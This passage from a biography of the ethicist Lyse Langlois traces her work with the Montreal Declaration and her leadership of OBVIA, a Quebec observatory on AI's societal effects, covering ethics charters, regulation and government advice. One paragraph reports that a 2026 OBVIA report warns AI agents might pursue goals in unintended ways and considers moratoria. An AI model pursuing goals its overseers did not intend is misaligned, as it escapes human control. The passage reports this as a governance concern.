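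She described this in Université Laval's *Menace ou opportunité* (2018), an interview published before a public discussion on algorithms that September. She rejected the common view that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear from data collection, citing Cambridge Analytica, which had used psychological profiles to identify the most easily influenced voters. She called for legal rules. She also wanted citizens and algorithm designers to be trained in ethical deliberation, as she had proposed for school principals in the 1990s.

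Langlois also served on the scientific committee of the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. Université de Montréal started the project at the November 2017 forum with a draft based on seven values, including privacy, justice and democracy. More than 500 citizens, experts and others then discussed it in 15 workshops, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*.

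The participants worked from stories set in 2025. In one, an AI system called AlterEgo helps a primary school teacher by detecting learning disabilities. Participants asked who would see the data and whether a child would have to live with the resulting profile throughout school. They recommended training in digital literacy for professionals, pupils and parents. The declaration's final version had ten principles, including new ones on topics such as solidarity and the environment. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is dated December 4, the day after the observatory's award.

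Langlois was one of 14 people on the scientific team, which also included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the work, and Langlois helped validate the text, according to Université Laval's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*. Of the 21 people credited with helping to organize and run the workshops, 14 were from Laval.

In 2019, just after the observatory's launch, Langlois gave a TEDxQuébec talk on whether AI would serve humans or humans would serve AI. She compared people online to snails, which leave a trail wherever they go, to explain how large technology companies can use personal data for marketing. She later called the talk the beginning of her commitment to research on the societal impacts of AI.

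The date is surprising because she had already won the grant, worked on the Declaration and spoken publicly about algorithms. It makes more sense if she meant her own research, since the earliest AI publication on her Laval page is from 2020. The FRQ had therefore chosen an experienced organizer and ethicist who was new to AI as a research subject to lead the observatory. She would have to rely on colleagues such as Laviolette for technical knowledge.

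## Directing OBVIA and working on AI governance, 2019 to 2026

Universities and colleges across Quebec employ most of OBVIA's researchers. The observatory gives some of them grants, brings people from different fields together and passes their findings on to public officials. OBVIA's *Rapport annuel 2019-2020*, which covers its first year under Langlois, lists a team of nine. The members studied AI and digital technology in seven areas: law, work, ethics and democracy, arts and media, education, health, and the environment and cities.

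In that first year, OBVIA gave three research teams nearly $160,000 each over three years. It also awarded seven scholarships, including one to Cécile Petitgand, a postdoctoral researcher at Université de Montréal who was studying how Quebec's university hospitals could adopt AI tools while limiting the risks.

### Partners and growth

Langlois and her team spent much of 2019 looking for partners abroad. They visited research centers in Oxford, Paris and Boston, and in Germany they met scientists, companies and the metalworkers' union. In June, Université Laval signed an agreement with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. Under the agreement, OBVIA's researchers would help study how AI affects jobs, working life and the economy. OBVIA and the OECD were still working together in 2025, when OBVIA helped launch a network on AI at work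 with the OECD, the International Labour Organization and the French research institute Inria, according to Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

Langlois had said in 2018 that the observatory should work with unions as well as industry. In January 2020 it held a conference on the future of the labor market with the Montreal company Element AI and a research center on globalization and work. Union representatives, researchers and AI producers discussed how AI was changing workplaces and how to regulate it.

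The annual report dates Langlois's TEDxQuébec talk to the same month, but her website gives 2019. The later date fits better with her description of the talk as the start of her AI research.

OBVIA had nearly 160 researchers in 2018 and more than 200 by 2020. By July 2026 it had more than 300, according to *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics*, a brief it submitted to Quebec's ombudsman (Nantel, Poisson and colleagues, 2026). In October 2023, the observatory announced a second FRQ grant, of 15 million dollars for 2023 to 2028. According to ULaval nouvelles, Langlois said the grant would support new research teams and young researchers, improve people's digital skills and involve the public in debates about AI. The grant was twice the size of the first, but membership also nearly doubled, so FRQ funding was still only about 10,000 dollars a year per researcher.

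The original plan was for a university in another region to take over as host after five years, but Langlois, still at Laval, remained executive director when Obvia announced its steering committee for 2024 to 2028. The new chair was Louise Blais, a former Canadian diplomat at the United Nations. None of the listed members came from a large technology company, whereas Google and IBM had been among the observatory's members and partners at its launch.

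### Digital tools in the pandemic

In March 2020, with a special grant from the FRQ, OBVIA set up a committee to study how the AI systems and digital tools used against COVID-19 were affecting society. Langlois wrote that its members met constantly during the crisis to inform public officials. One tool under discussion in many countries was the exposure-notification app, which warns phone owners that they have spent time near an infected person.

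In a February 2021 article in *The Conversation*, Langlois and nine colleagues proposed three conditions for more responsible digital tools in a health emergency. Her co-authors included Catherine Régis, a legal scholar, and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, the CIRANO head who had been involved in creating the observatory. Because ten people wrote the article, it is better evidence of their shared position than of Langlois's own views.

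That year Langlois and the legal scholar Céline Castets-Renard also produced an issue of the journal *Éthique publique* on algorithmic governance. In one article, Karine Gentelet and a colleague examined how technological responses to COVID-19 overlooked marginalized people. Nantel and her co-authors drew on this article in 2026, explaining that an AI system that predicts future needs from data on a service's current users can't detect the needs of people who don't use it. Similarly, exposure-notification apps don't warn people without a suitable phone, and health officials who relied on the apps could underestimate the risk in places where many people lack one.

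### What ethical charters can do

Langlois gave her longest account of her views on AI governance in a chapter written with Régis. Springer published it in a book in early 2021, according to JusticIA's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021). The chapter is about ethical charters, in which companies, governments and other groups state the values they want people to follow when building or using AI.

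Researchers had counted 84 AI ethics charters by 2020. Langlois and Régis thought the charters had done some good by starting a public debate. Because the charters weren't binding, people may have spoken more candidly about AI than they would have about a draft law. But industry lobbyists had replaced demanding principles with vaguer ones. Expert groups had few ethicists compared with company representatives, and few members from poorer countries. Developers also found the principles hard to apply. In one survey, 79 percent of technology workers wanted more practical help with ethical questions.

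Langlois and Régis proposed "formalization," which means working out when and how an organization can make a charter's principles part of its normal practice. For example, to formalize a signed charter that promises fairness, a hospital's managers would have to decide who checks a new diagnostic tool for unfair errors, at what point in the purchase, and who has the authority to cancel the order.

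Langlois and Régis judged existing charters by three aims that the philosopher Jean-François Malherbe had set for ethics: to give people a place to deliberate, to give them tools to assess the results of their decisions, and to lead them to rethink how they organize work and society. They thought the Montreal Declaration met the first two aims, but they had too little information to tell whether it had changed anyone's working methods. This was a fair judgment from Langlois, who had served on the Declaration's scientific committee and whose observatory had adopted it as its own charter. She and Régis thought the IEEE, an engineers' association, had come closest to the third aim by turning its principles into technical standards.

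Some philosophers object that an organization can't turn ethics into procedure without losing the critical thinking that makes it ethics. Langlois and Régis agreed that this could happen, but argued that ethics could both regulate behavior and keep people thinking as long as those affected kept discussing the values involved. They offered more argument than evidence for this, and quoted another scholar's remark that researchers had written almost nothing on putting AI ethics into practice.

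Both women signed the whole chapter, but Régis probably contributed more to the second half, on law, which cites several of her works, while the first half draws on organizational ethics, Langlois's field. The second half describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who can act before they understand a technology or wait until they do, when companies have invested too much to accept limits. While legislatures wait, charters can at least help identify the problems and the principles to make binding.

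Not every principle can become law. "Justice" alone is too vague to define what a company must do, but many legal systems already include respect for a person's autonomy. Régis had used a principle from the Montreal Declaration to argue that patients should have the right to refuse a doctor's use of an AI tool, not only to know about it. The chapter favors United Nations leadership on international rules, since the UN is more distant from industry than most other bodies and can use international law.

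### The warning against checklists

In 2023, Langlois co-wrote the OBVIA report *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA* ("Ethics at the heart of AI") with seven others, including Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who had led the work on the Montreal Declaration, and Luc Bégin, a founder of IDÉA. *Ethics at the heart of AI* calls for everyone involved in developing AI to reflect on ethics at every stage and discuss it with others.

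According to Université Laval's summary of an interview about the report, Langlois warned that a checklist could reduce ethics to a formality and called for mandatory ethics courses.

Her worry would apply, for example, to a company testing software that ranks job applicants. An employee truthfully ticks "yes" on a form to confirm that the company has removed names and addresses from the files. The software may still give low scores to people with gaps in their careers, many of them mothers. The form may not mention this problem, so someone has to think of it.

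Langlois had seen school principals misapply policies in much the same way in the 1990s. Yet her TERA method includes a list of questions that a tired manager could answer just as mechanically. Having to prepare a defense of the decision gives some protection against this. Whether a list encourages thought or replaces it depends a good deal on who uses it and how much time they have.

Z-Inspection, a method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, is closer to what Langlois recommends. At different points in the system's life, assessors write scenarios of how people might use it and look for ethical tensions in them. OBVIA has partnered with the project, and Langlois sits on its advisory board, according to OBVIA's *New Partnership with Z-Inspection®*.

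In arguing for compulsory courses, she extended to AI what she had proposed for school administrators in 1999. But as with managers, courses would do little for an engineer who sees a problem and keeps quiet for fear of reprisals. They would therefore work best alongside the formalization she and Régis had recommended.

### Generative AI and the case for regulation

OBVIA turned to generative AI after the release of ChatGPT. *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT* (Marchildon, Boine et al., 2024), which Langlois wrote with ten others, considers the problems the technology raised and what might be done about them. She also took part in a 2024 dialogue on the major risks of generative AI with Yoshua Bengio and five others. The published list of participants gives the other six names in alphabetical order and hers last, so she may have been the host.

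She alone signed the preface to OBVIA's 2025 status report, so her own opinions are easier to identify there. She described a "flagrant" lack of regulation and a technology that private or state interests largely controlled. She thought ethical frameworks could still guide people where there were no AI laws. But without common standards, training and accountability, these frameworks might be merely symbolic, or "cosmetics" for harmful practices.

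In 2021, she and Régis credited charters with keeping work on AI governance going while legislation could not advance. In 2025, she had more doubts about what ethics could achieve without the law.

The legal section of the same report, by Vincent Gautrais, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sébastien Gambs, both supports and complicates her argument. They thought some recent ethical frameworks in Quebec were so soft that people had interpreted them as a refusal to deal with AI through law. They warned that a company could "cheat" by choosing whichever measure of fairness made its system look best. But they praised Quebec's 2021 privacy law, which some considered stricter than Europe's. Quebec's public bodies and companies therefore had legal obligations, although small businesses often failed to comply.

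The three researchers also had reservations about the European Union's AI law. It bans a few uses, but it mostly requires companies to show that they have been careful, which they often do by producing internal policies and records of their efforts. This closely resembles the checklist problem, but with legal force. A new law would not automatically satisfy Langlois, and much would depend on whether outside auditors could test what companies wrote.

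The preface also mentions the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio and discussed at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Langlois noted that experts' reactions differed and credited the report with stimulating debate, but she didn't say whether she agreed with its findings. Her own concerns were more immediate: unreliable systems, hidden uses, unequal power and the effects on work. She objected, for example, to websites that named a chatbot "employee of the month" before anyone had asked how it would affect the workplace.

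OBVIA's researchers gave more attention to loss of control the following year. In the observatory's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Aliya Affdal, Hazar Haidar and Emmanuelle Marceau discussed AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They cited Bengio's warnings that such systems might pursue goals in ways people did not intend, and asked whether governments should consider moratoria or limits on capability. Langlois had barely touched on these questions in her preface, but agents had advanced quickly since the previous edition, so the change does not prove that the three researchers disagreed with her.

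### Advice to governments

From November 2019, OBVIA researchers helped Quebec's Treasury Board secretariat prepare a strategy for bringing AI into public administration, and the government adopted one for 2021 to 2026. Langlois reports that she has also represented the Quebec government on the board of the Montreal Center of International Expertise in AI since 2020, and that in June 2022 she joined an expert committee that advises the minister of cybersecurity and digital technology on policy.

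In 2023, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec began work on recommendations for governing AI. Langlois co-led its working group on democracy, culture and the environment. She and two colleagues wrote a report on these subjects, dated January 15, 2024. The council presented its main report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), to the government that February.

In the 2025 status report, Gautrais and his colleagues wrote that Quebec had passed few new laws despite repeated calls for action. In October 2025, the province did pass a law on digital identity, a system for proving who you are online.

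Meanwhile, public bodies kept using AI and other automated tools. Nantel and her co-authors cited a public inventory of 258 algorithms in the Quebec administration. One helps the tax agency choose which files to examine, and others support efforts to keep pupils from dropping out, a problem Langlois had studied at Trois-Rivières. In a 2025 survey, nearly 45 percent of respondents opposed the government's use of AI. The brief recommended clear ways to challenge an algorithm's mistakes, and offline services as fast and as good as the digital ones.

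In October 2025, Langlois and Tania Saba, a professor of industrial relations at Université de Montréal, submitted OBVIA's contribution to a federal consultation on Canada's AI priorities, *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Saba and Langlois, 2025). The French version, *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (Obvia, 2025), includes headings on citizen participation, protection for Canadian culture and media, and open public projects. OBVIA also recommended that Canada lead on disclosure standards for trustworthy AI. OBVIA reported that civil society organizations later held their own consultation because of concerns about how the government had prepared its national strategy.

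Langlois was thus advising a government that funded her observatory and that she represented on another board. This could have made her reluctant to criticize it, though the 2025 status report, published under her scientific direction, contains blunt criticism of Quebec's record. It is harder to tell how much difference her advice made, because she worked on committees and in teams, and the government could have taken the same ideas from many other people.

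### The year in Korea and the interim director

In the fall of 2025, Langlois left for a year at Korea University in Seoul, invited by its School of Cybersecurity and Privacy. OBVIA said the invitation grew out of two years of collaboration and a memorandum of understanding from the spring of 2024. Her first tasks included chairing a panel on the societal impacts of technology at an international symposium. Two OBVIA colleagues also took part: Hugo Loiseau was to speak on regulation and cybersecurity, and Gambs on "ethics washing," when a company uses talk of ethics to make a doubtful practice look acceptable.

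According to Obvia, Langlois represented the observatory at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on December 2 and 3, 2025. In 2021, she and Régis had pointed to technical standards as a way for ethical principles to influence how people work.

Saba became interim executive director for the year. She had been OBVIA's scientific director for equity, diversity and inclusion and, like Langlois, came from industrial relations. Langlois kept her title while away. The federal submission of October 2025 lists her as general director, and the report on the Seoul summit lists her as executive director and founder. The 2025 status report credits Langlois with scientific direction, but the 2026 edition credits Saba.

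The Korea year was due to end in the fall of 2026, and it is unclear who has directed OBVIA since then. The latest dated evidence that Saba led it is the 2026 status report. The July 2026 brief to the ombudsman lists its authors and two scientific directors but no executive director.
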